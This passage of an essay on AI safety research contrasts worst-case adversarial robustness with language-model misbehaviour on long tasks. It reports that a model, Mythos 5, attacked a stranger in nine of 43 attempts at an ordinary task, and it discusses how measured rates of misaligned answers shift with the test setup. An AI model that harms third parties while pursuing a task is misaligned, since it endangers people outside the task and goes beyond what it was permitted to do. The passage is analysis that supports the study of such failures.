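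But the comparison concerns the worst case, where an attacker searches for the most damaging input. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger while doing an ordinary, difficult task, without anyone searching for an input that would cause this. It failed in nine of 43 attempts. A model could be safe on nearly all user requests and still have adversarial inputs, or it could resist clever attackers reasonably well but misbehave on long tasks. Progress on one problem doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. Gilmer and colleagues found, for example, that a network that resisted tiny perturbations failed when the background changed.

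Research on language models also lacks an agreed measure like robust accuracy. Betley and colleagues' rate of misaligned answers fell from 20% to 6% with a different set of questions, and the figure for Nief and colleagues' student model fell from 97.9% to 0.9% with a different system prompt. None of these figures is obviously the true one. Two teams can therefore disagree about whether an effect exists when they have only measured it differently, as partly happened with subliminal learning.

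Developers also replace language models within months, while old image classifiers remain available for new tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by November Järviniemi and colleagues were comparing it with successors that almost never made the same kind of attack. The improvement came from changes to training that outsiders can't inspect, so they can't use it to determine which explanation of the original attack was right.
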